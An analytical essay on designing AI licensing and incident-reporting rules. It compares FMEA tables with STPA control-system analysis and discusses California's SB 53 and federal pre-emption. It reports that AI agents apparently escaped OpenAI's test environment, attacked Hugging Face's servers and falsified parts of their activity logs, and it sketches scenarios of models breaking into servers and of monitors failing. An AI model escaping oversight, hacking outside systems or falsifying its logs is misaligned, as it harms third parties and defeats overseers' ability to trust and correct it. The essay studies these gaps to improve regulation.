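Reducing one failure can make another worse. A threshold ten times lower, at 10^24 FLOP, would cover many of the capable models that T1 describes, but it would also at least double the total number of models covered, judging by the draft treaty's counts. If first-year applications doubled from 15 to 30 and then grew at the same rate, the backlog after four years would more than triple, from 64 to 198, because the agency would still complete only 20 reviews a year.

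Several other actions in the tables have side effects of this kind:

| Action | Row it helps | Row it can worsen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a deadline for licensing decisions | L2: delay | L1: expertise, or L5: wrongful refusal | Reviewers who run out of time approve models they have not tested, or refuse them to be safe |
| Restrict reviewers' later jobs | L3: capture | L1: expertise | Specialists who may want to work in the industry do not apply |
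| Fine developers for silence | R1: no report | R3: nobody acts | Developers report everything, and officials overlook the serious cases |
| Start the reporting clock at discovery | R2: late report | R1: no report | A developer that never looks for incidents never starts the clock |

California's SB 53 shows how a legislature can worsen one failure by reducing another. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, excluded models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue level that defines a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. These changes reduce the burden on companies that pose little danger, but they also make it more likely that the heavier duties won't cover a dangerous model.

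The changes may still have been worth making, because audit requirements have no effect if the bill containing them does not become law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local recounts.

A team can find most of these conflicts in perhaps an afternoon by rereading its table as if the legislature had already adopted the proposed actions. This shows which rows get worse, but measuring by how much requires a calculation like the one above.

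### One cause behind several failures

Regulators often rely on several controls because all of them are unlikely to fail at once. Suppose that a dangerous model does lasting harm only if three controls fail: the reviewers' tests, the sample audits of developers' records, and the staff who read incident reports. Each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

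0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Suppose three controls would all fail together once in a thousand times if their failures were independent. But all three depend on the agency's budget. If there is a one-in-twenty chance of a budget cut that disables all of them, they fail together at least one time in twenty, which is at least 50 times as often.

The occurrence scores would stay the same, because each control might still fail one time in ten overall, with the budget causing half of those failures. Improving the controls one by one would not help much. Even if the agency eliminated every failure unrelated to money, all three controls would still fail together one time in twenty. The agency would do better to pay for one of them from a separate source, such as a levy on developers.

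Licensed models can share a weakness in the same way. Mehta's example is a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, discovered at one company. It may also work on similar systems at other companies before they can respond through their own reviews. An agency that examined 20 such models separately could make a reasonable decision about each one and still license the same weakness in all of them.

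Similarly, surveys that rate risks separately do not show how much the risks overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. Assuming no new measures against the risks, the experts estimated, on average, a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities within five years and a 16.6% chance from competition between developers or states. The chance of at least one would be about 35% if the two were independent, but only 21.5% if every catastrophe from competition also involved dangerous capabilities.

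The separate ratings cannot show which figure is closer, although the survey defines competition as making developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies.

### Federal pre-emption of state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on advanced AI, so a table for one state could list the other two as backups. If officials in California never hear of an incident, those in New York might. But a single act of Congress could pre-empt, or override, all three laws.

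Congress has so far declined to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national policy and to withhold some broadband funding from those states.

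The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. It planned to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations, or are otherwise illegal, according to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. But Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating the task force does not itself displace any state law. The task force has to win its cases, whereas Congress overrode state rules on airline prices by passing a statute.

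Two states changed course anyway. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the letter was the reason. If so, it stopped three controls at once. The sponsor, Doug Fiefia, intends to reintroduce the bill, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

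The AI company xAI sued in April over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). The governor signed a weaker replacement in May, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy group EPIC saying the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

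A legal threat may therefore weaken a control even if no court upholds it. But Colorado's law addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, and other states have continued to legislate. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group asked for a veto, and California's SB 53 is still in force. The order does not appear to have invalidated any state AI law so far.

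Federal bills could have a larger effect. A June 2026 discussion draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI systems and created federal transparency and audit duties. The duties and the limits on states would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States would have regained their powers when the federal duties ended, but a state with no law ready would have needed time to pass one.

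A single clause in the later FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The wording covers future state laws more clearly than existing ones. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed turning the clause into a "floor", so that more protective state laws would survive. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

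Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable argument about cost. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small businesses. CCIA has estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly companies would adopt AI.

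The FRONTIER Act would also replace the state duties it removes, since it sets national standards on the same subjects (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). One good control can be better than several that share a weakness. For example, a federal duty that failed one time in 50 would be more reliable than three state duties that a common cause disabled one time in 20, but it would have no backup when it failed. A federal floor would keep the stronger state laws as backups, although somebody would have to decide which ones count as more protective.

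California could also give up some independence voluntarily. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says that the state's emergency office may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. That would save developers from reporting twice, but neither government would then receive a report of an event that the federal definition left out.

General law is the backup most likely to survive pre-emption. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would let states keep enforcing general laws against AI developers, for example to prevent fraud and protect consumers, even though it says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception. A federal AI statute might therefore leave intact cases like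 California's suit against OpenAI, which was brought under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. But such lawsuits usually come after the damage and are a poor substitute for a review before release.

The backup in row R4 is to put reporting duties in a statute. A state statute protects those duties from a new governor, but Congress could still override it. A team should therefore note beside each backup what it depends on, including whose law could override it.

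### A loop between reports and the threshold

To revise the threshold sensibly, officials need evidence about which models cause harm. Incident reports should supply much of it, but in the example regime they cover only models above the threshold. If dangerous models fall below it, their incidents go unreported and officials lack that evidence. This gap in reporting grows as training methods improve and dangerous models need less compute.

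The following invented figures show how misleading the reports could become. Developers report half of the incidents that involve covered models.

| Year | Serious incidents | Share involving covered models | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 30% | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 10% | 2 |

Reports halve while incidents quadruple. Officials who see only the last column might conclude that the rule is working, or even that they could safely raise the threshold.

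This loop is awkward to put in a table. An analyst should enter each failure at the function where it begins, but here the missing reports and the outdated threshold help cause each other. The analyst can list each failure as a cause in the other's row, but the scores will not show that the problem gets worse with each cycle.

Ziosi describes a dilemma in which legislators who act early may entrench bad policies, while those who wait may leave society exposed. California's SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by generating evidence for later rules, but it provides only a weak way to turn that evidence into revisions. According to the California Assembly analysis, an earlier version allowed the attorney general to change which developers the law covers. Legislators replaced that power with a yearly report in which the state's technology department recommends changes, so any change now requires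 a new law.

There has also been little evidence. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying (Mission Local).

Information from outside the reporting system partly broke the loop. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its own systems, and OpenAI later asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). But this required the victim to notice the attack and a company to be willing to discuss it. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

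For a reporting system that would begin as a voluntary pilot, Mehta proposes reviewing the standard report format at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk. A scheduled review makes somebody check whether the rule still works, but it does not provide data about models the rule leaves out. The example regime could collect that data through a short incident form for developers of models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, or by testing a yearly sample of capable models below the threshold. Either would add to the agency's workload, so the team would have to check the effect on R3.

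How often such loops occur in practice is uncertain. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, describe a "mutually reinforcing system" of failures in government bodies that use AI. When no unit is responsible for an incident, nobody starts the right procedures. Overloaded security teams cannot do the monitoring that legal compliance requires, and compliance problems take up the time managers would need for reform. What the paper calls "speed asymmetry" makes all of this worse, because an employee can adopt an AI tool in minutes while a new rule takes months or years.

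The paper offers more evidence for the individual failures than for the links between them. Salahuddin and colleagues drew ten causes from a structured review of earlier literature and kept only those with documented support. For example, they cite a survey in which 66% of security teams could not keep up with their alerts. The survey is evidence of overload, but it does not show that overload leads to compliance failures that in turn cause more overload. Salahuddin and colleagues leave interviews, case studies and a structured expert survey to later work. The paper also covers organisations that use AI rather than agencies that regulate it, so its argument applies to the example regime only by analogy, though the analogy is plausible.

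An agency could check for these interactions in its own work with fairly little effort. It could record the hours reviewers spend on each model as the queue grows, and list the evidence behind each decision to change or keep the threshold. If review hours per model stayed constant and officials regularly used evidence about smaller models, the interactions would not be happening.

### Harm when every part works as written

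Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, partly by distilling a larger one. The model is below the threshold, so the developer needs no licence. The model later breaks into another company's server and copies passwords, but nobody is injured. If the legislature has limited reportable incidents to those involving death, injury or very large losses, the agency never hears of the break-in, even though the developer has obeyed the law and the officials have done their jobs.

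Fixing only one of the two gaps would not produce a report. If the legislature widened the definition of an incident to cover this event, the reporting duty still would not apply, because the model is below the threshold. Extending the duty to smaller models would not be enough either unless the definition also changed. A team that treated the gaps as separate rows might fix only the easier one and expect to receive reports.

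The attack on Hugging Face is a real example of the gap in the definition. A deputy director of California's emergency office, Jonathan Snow, told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The known facts suggest why none of them applied:

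| Kind of incident | Why the attack probably did not qualify |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, and harm results | The agents were after test material on another company's servers |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm; such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Nobody has reported harm on that scale |
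| The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test | The agents falsified parts of their activity logs, but during a test |

The emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is defensible, since many minor reports would make serious ones harder to find. But an attack by about 700 agents on an outside company was not minor, and a definition that excludes it is hard to reconcile with the purpose of gathering evidence about dangerous AI.

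State Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it had several triggers. He wrote the bill, so his view should be treated with some caution. Still, having several kinds of triggers is sensible, because an event that does not meet one may meet another.

### Interface rows and fault trees

Defenders of FMEA can reply that competent analysts do not treat rows as isolated. They add interface rows, in which the item under study is the handover between two parts. The rows for the example regime could be:

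| Row | Function of the handover | Failure mode | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1: threshold to licence | Send the agency no more applications than it can review | Applications outgrow the agency's capacity | Forecast three years of applications before changing the threshold, and fund reviewers to match |
| X2: reports to revision | Give officials evidence about models on both sides of the threshold | Reports come only from models above it | Collect short reports on smaller models, and test a yearly sample |
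| X3: licence to reports | Reveal harm from models that the review missed or never covered | The model is below the threshold, or the event is outside the definition | Check both definitions every year against a list of real incidents |

Handovers also fail inside companies. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its test environment, but the training run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened (International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested the claim. If it is accurate, the alarm worked and the reviewers eventually acted, but the alarm did not trigger an automatic stop. OpenAI has admitted that before the July attack it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important (KPBS's *California sues OpenAI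 over hacking risks*, 2026).

Analysts can also draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted outcome and works down to the combinations of events that could produce it. For example, the agency fails to learn of a serious incident if the model is below the threshold or the event is outside the definition. If the threshold excludes 30% of serious incidents, the definition excludes 50%, and the two gaps are unrelated, the agency misses 65% of incidents even when developers report everything they must. Separate rows would not show this combined figure. Fixing only the definition would reduce it to 30%, and fixing only the threshold would reduce it to 50%.

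A fault tree can also show a budget cut as one event that disables three controls. The tree then gives the correct probability, at least one in twenty, as long as the analyst includes the budget.

With these additions, the method deals with some of the five interactions much better than with others:

| Interaction | Would an interface row catch it? | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| A queue weakens the reviews | Yes, as a mismatch between applications and capacity (X1) | A year-by-year calculation, to show when the queue starts and how fast it grows |
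| A remedy creates a new failure | Yes, if the team checks the handovers again after each proposed change | Figures for the size of the side effect |
| One cause disables several controls | Usually not, because the controls may have no direct contact | A fault tree, and a list of the money, staff and laws that controls share |
| Weak reports keep the threshold outdated | Only the missing evidence (X2) | A model with feedback, to show that the gap widens itself |
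| Every part works as written | Yes, if the function describes the intended result and not just the legal text (X3) | A fault tree, to combine the gaps |

The defence is therefore right about a good deal. A team with interface rows and a fault tree could find conflicting remedies, shared causes, and harm that no single rule covers. For the queue, the team would need only a spreadsheet with a line for each year.

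The loop is harder to handle because an ordinary fault tree cannot include an event among its own causes. The analyst has to cut the loop somewhere or draw a separate tree for each year, and will probably do so only after suspecting that the loop exists. Such a loop is easier to find in a diagram that shows the regime as a control system and marks what information each decision-maker receives.

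## Analysing the same regime as a control system

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards by examining who controls what in a system and how those controllers learn what is happening. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson proposed the theory behind it in the early 2000s, and engineers have since used STPA on aircraft, cars and railways.

This analysis assumes that a control system can create risk while every component behaves exactly as intended, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. For example, a thermostat installed beside a radiator may switch the heating off while the rest of the room is still cold. A table of broken parts would omit this problem because the thermostat, the radiator and the boiler all work.

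### The four steps

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps:

1. Name the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. Check how each command could become unsafe.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain why somebody would give an unsafe command, or why a safe one would not work.

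A controller is any person, organisation or program that gives commands. Each controller acts on a picture of the thing it controls. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) calls this picture the controller's process model. If the process model is wrong, a controller can follow its rules and still give a dangerous command.

### The loss and the hazard

In the example regime, the loss is large-scale harm to the public caused by an AI model. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst, and that people inside the system can influence. Rismani and colleagues give the example of builders repairing a roof, who can put a fence around its edge but not around the neighbour's. Similarly, the agency can influence which models criminals are able to use, even though it cannot eliminate criminals.

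One hazard for the regime could be:

H1: A model can affect people or computers outside its developer's company while its safeguards do not match its dangerous abilities.

This hazard adapts one from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. If it covered only models "on the market", the analysis would miss harm during testing, as rows L1 to L5 did. Hindsight partly explains the broader wording, because the attack on Hugging Face had already exposed that gap.

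The analyst then turns the hazard into a requirement that a model's safeguards always match its abilities. Carlucci and colleagues add that if this requirement fails, somebody must notice the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The example regime does not give anyone this job.

### Commands and reports in the example regime

The control structure has five links:

| Controller | Controls | Commands going down | Reports coming up |
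|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Agency | The statute, the threshold and the budget | None that the law requires |
| Agency | Assessors | Which models to test, and by when | Test results and advice |
| Agency | Developers | Grant or refuse a licence | Notifications, applications and incident reports |
| Assessors | Developers | Requests for records and for access to the model | The records and the access |
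| Developers | Models | Training, safeguards, updates and withdrawal from use | Test results and logs of use |

The assessors are the agency's own reviewers, unless the legislature lets private firms do the work.

The analyst can see several weaknesses before considering any particular command. The legislature fixed the threshold, but nobody is required to tell it whether the threshold still works. For a model below the threshold, the agency gives no commands and receives no reports, so the developer is the model's only controller.

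The agency also depends on developers for nearly everything it knows. Notifications, applications and incident reports all come from them, and even the assessors need their cooperation to test the models. A developer that honestly misjudges its own model could therefore mislead the agency through all these channels at once.

Finally, the agency can permit a release but cannot reverse it. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar imbalance in AI companies' published safety frameworks, which name someone who may expand a model's use but no one who may reduce it. They caution that companies may have given someone the authority to reduce use without saying so publicly.

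### Four unsafe ways to grant a licence

The analyst now takes one command, "grant a licence", and checks it in four forms:

| Form | Example of an unsafe case |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agency refuses a corrected version of a model, so the public keeps using the old version with its known weakness |
| Given when harmful | The agency licenses a model whose safeguards cannot contain a dangerous ability |
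| Given too early or too late | The agency grants the licence before the developer has installed the promised safeguards, or leaves a corrected version in the queue for months |
| Kept in force too long | The licence remains valid after the model has become more dangerous |

According to Rismani and colleagues, a full description of an unsafe command names the controller, the command, the form, the context and the hazard. For the last row, the description would be "The agency keeps a licence in force too long, after the developer has made the model more capable, which leads to H1." The context is essential because granting a licence is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. The analyst does not yet look for causes or existing controls.

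Several of these cases involve updates. If every new version needs a new licence, an urgent correction may have to wait behind other applications. A sensible rule would let developers release corrections immediately but require new tests for updates that add abilities.

### A licence that outlasts its evidence

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe command could come about. In this invented one, the agency's picture of a model was accurate when it granted the licence but is nine months out of date when the harm occurs:

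| Time since the licence | Event | What the agency believes | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | Reviewers test the model, and the agency licenses it | It cannot break into a well-protected server | It cannot |
| 4 months | The developer trains it further, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP | The same | It can break in with an expert's help |
| 7 months | Customers connect it to tools for finding software flaws | The same | It can break in without help |
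| 9 months | Criminals use it to shut down several hospitals | The same | It can break in without help |
| 9 months and 15 days | The developer reports the incident | It is dangerous | It can break in without help, and it is still on sale |

Nobody except the criminals has broken a rule. The reviewers tested the model competently, and the decision to license it was right at the time. The further training was far below 10^25 FLOP, so the developer did not have to notify the agency. The incident report arrived on time.

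The agency's picture stayed the same because nothing in the regime would have corrected it between the licence and the attack. One way a process model can fail, according to Mylius, is that nobody updates it when the situation changes. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar gap inside AI companies, where monitoring may still be designed for the old model after an upgrade.

The scenario suggests several changes to the regime:

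- The developer repeats its tests for dangerous abilities after every significant update and reports any result above a stated level.
- Reviewers retest each licensed model every six months, using the kinds of tools that customers could add.
- The agency can suspend a licence as soon as it has good evidence of H1, without waiting for an incident.

The first change would have revealed the danger in month four. A retest in month six would also have revealed it, and if that retest had included tools, reviewers might have discovered the more serious ability before customers did. A retest without tools would have missed that ability, and the next retest would have come three months after the attack.

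Retesting takes time, however. If the agency licensed 20 models in its first year and repeated the full review of each in the second, it would have no time for new applications. If a retest took a tenth of the time of a full review, retesting 20 models twice a year would take as long as four full reviews. That would leave time to review 16 new models, but retesting would take more time as the agency issued more licences.

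### What the earlier rows already contained

Most of these findings have a counterpart in the failure-mode tables:

| Finding | Closest row | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| The agency licenses a dangerous model | L1, L3 and L4 | Nothing |
| The agency delays or refuses a corrected version | L2 and L5 | The public stays exposed to a weakness that the developer has already fixed |
| The licence comes before the safeguards | None | The whole finding |
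| The licence outlasts its evidence | T3 | The licence has no end date, and nobody has to update the agency's picture of the model |
| The agency cannot withdraw a licence | R3 | Nothing |
| Nearly all information comes through the developer | R1 | One honest mistake can distort several reports at once |

The second finding is another reason to raise L2's severity score, because delay can keep a dangerous version in use.

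The analyst could recover most of the other rows by examining further commands. For "set the threshold", a number set too high leads to T1, one set too low leads to T2, and one kept in force too long leads to T4. For "require incident reports", R4 covers the legislature ending the duty too soon. T2 and L5 would still be incomplete, because a harmless model waiting for a licence does not lead to H1. To include them fully, the team would have to name a second loss, such as the public going without useful technology.

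Some of the new findings come from the wording of the questions. The six questions behind the failure-mode tables included "stop doing it too soon" but not "do it too early" or "continue too long", although the US Department of Defense's list of typical failures has both. A team could add those two questions without adopting STPA. The dependence on developers, however, became visible only when the diagram showed where the agency's information comes from.

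A second analysis of any kind would probably have found something new. In the English hospital study, most of the failures on each team's list were missing from the other's, although both teams used FMEA. STPA's new findings are useful, but they are weak evidence that it is the better method.

### Published studies of AI

Researchers have applied STPA to AI several times, but none of the five studies below analysed a regulator:

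| Study | What it analysed | Type of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mylius | An AI agent doing research inside an AI company | Company |
| Carlucci and colleagues | An AI coding agent inside a typical leading developer | Company |
| Rismani and colleagues | A medical warning system, an insulin controller and image generators | Organisations that develop or use AI |
| Barrett and colleagues | A general control loop containing AI, with an intelligence agency as the example | Public body that uses AI |
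| de Troya and colleagues | A welfare tool in a Dutch city | Public body that uses software, and the bodies above it |

Mylius started from an existing outline of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Mylius then used STPA to add organisational causes to the technical ones. For example, security staff may detect a problem but lack the authority to stop the work when research managers object. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found these causes too.

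Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, including company safety frameworks and legislation. They identified six losses and eight hazards, and drew a structure with three controllers: the safety team, the software engineers and the AI agent. In one of their scenarios, the safety team shuts the agent down too late because the warning was delayed or the company's decision procedure took too long. A power to suspend licences could fail in the same way if the agency needed weeks to use it.

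They also used two related methods. One, the functional resonance analysis method, is designed to find harm that builds up from small variations in ordinary work. They inferred from it that a company might gradually relax several safeguards at once because all are under the same pressure to save time. They therefore want regulators to collect regular operating figures, such as the time between an alert and a response. Collecting these figures seems a good idea for the example regime too, since a licence application describes safeguards on a single date. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that safeguards weaken this way in practice, because that would require companies' internal data.

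Rismani and colleagues asked whether STPA needs changes for use on AI. They tried it on a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses, and programs that generate images for storyboards. STPA's four steps worked for all three, but analysts had to allow for differences in how opaque, autonomous and unpredictable the systems were.

Barrett and colleagues produced a set of prompts for finding causes of lost control by examining each part of a simple control loop in turn, including the controller, the process it controls, the sensors and the delays between them. Their work does not yet fully cover systems with more than one controller, such as AI regulation in the United States, where federal agencies, states and courts can all give commands to the same developer.

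*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to public regulation. It examines Avola, a program that applies the written rules for welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. In two workshops, six people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups annotated printed maps of the system, adding bodies and complaint routes missing from the city's entry in a public register of algorithms. The researchers combined the six maps into one, which extended from the caseworker to the national parliament, and used it for the STPA.

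In one of the resulting scenarios, the city handles each complaint separately and never looks for a pattern, so it never asks the program's developer to correct a repeated error. The city's assessment gave no error figures, on the grounds that errors were too marginal to count. An AI licensing agency could make the same mistake if its staff closed incident reports one at a time. The scenario is a plausible weakness rather than a documented failure, because De Troya and colleagues did not show that Avola had wrongly denied anyone benefits.

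### Experiments that compare the two methods

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods on the same car safety system, which warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second then used FMEA, working from the same documents without looking at the earlier results.

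FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Thirteen were common to both, so eight came only from FMEA and nine only from STPA. Sulaman and colleagues judged the results similar. They also note that people involved in developing STPA had carried out earlier comparisons that favoured it.

The result gives some reason to doubt claims that STPA makes FMEA obsolete, but with only one analyst per method, differences between the methods could be due to the analysts. The experiment also used a braking system, which has a known design and a clear purpose. STPA may have a larger advantage where organisations interact, but this experiment could not test that.

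A larger experiment did find a difference. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply FMEA, STPA and fault trees to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. The students identified more safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. They rated the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) compared STPA and a security version of it with a relative of FMEA, and similarly concluded that STPA could take longer but could help analysts find more hazards.

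These experiments counted hazards or requirements, not accidents that the analyses would have prevented, so a longer list could contain more unimportant items. Mylius cites more practical evidence from a five-month pilot study at Google. Two engineers working part-time found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but people who had used the method made this judgement in hindsight.

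### Limits of the control diagram

The results depend on what the analyst includes in the diagram. The diagram of the example regime leaves out customers, so an analyst who relied strictly on it could have missed the step in the loss scenario where customers made the model more dangerous by adding tools. It also leaves out cloud companies and foreign regulators, which might give the agency information that does not come from the developer. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different structures and find different hazards.

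The choice of what to draw can also be political. De Troya and colleagues found that city staff added political bodies to the map, while civil society staff added ways to complain. A member of the ombudsman's staff described the link between citizen and caseworker as "the only human connection" on the map. A developer and a safety campaigner might disagree in the same way about a map of AI regulation, so an agency should have both check it before starting the analysis.

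STPA does not rank its findings either. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left theirs unranked because they had no data on how often the problems occur. The lack of a ranking is a disadvantage for an agency with a small budget, though FMEA's rankings can mislead. In the table by Sulaman and colleagues, an attacker posing as one of the car's sensors had the highest possible severity but the lowest risk priority number of all 21 rows. Since STPA links each unsafe command to a hazard and a loss, a team can at least start with the commands that could lead to the worst loss.

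The method can also take a lot of work. The diagram of the example regime contains about a dozen commands, and checking each in four forms takes 48 steps, slightly more than the 42 prompts for the failure-mode tables. If 30 of the 48 checks found an unsafe command, and each had three plausible causes, the team would have to write 90 loss scenarios. Mylius replies that a team can apply STPA gradually, beginning with the losses that matter most. An agency with few staff could draw the whole diagram, which takes relatively little time, and write full scenarios only for granting, keeping and withdrawing a licence.
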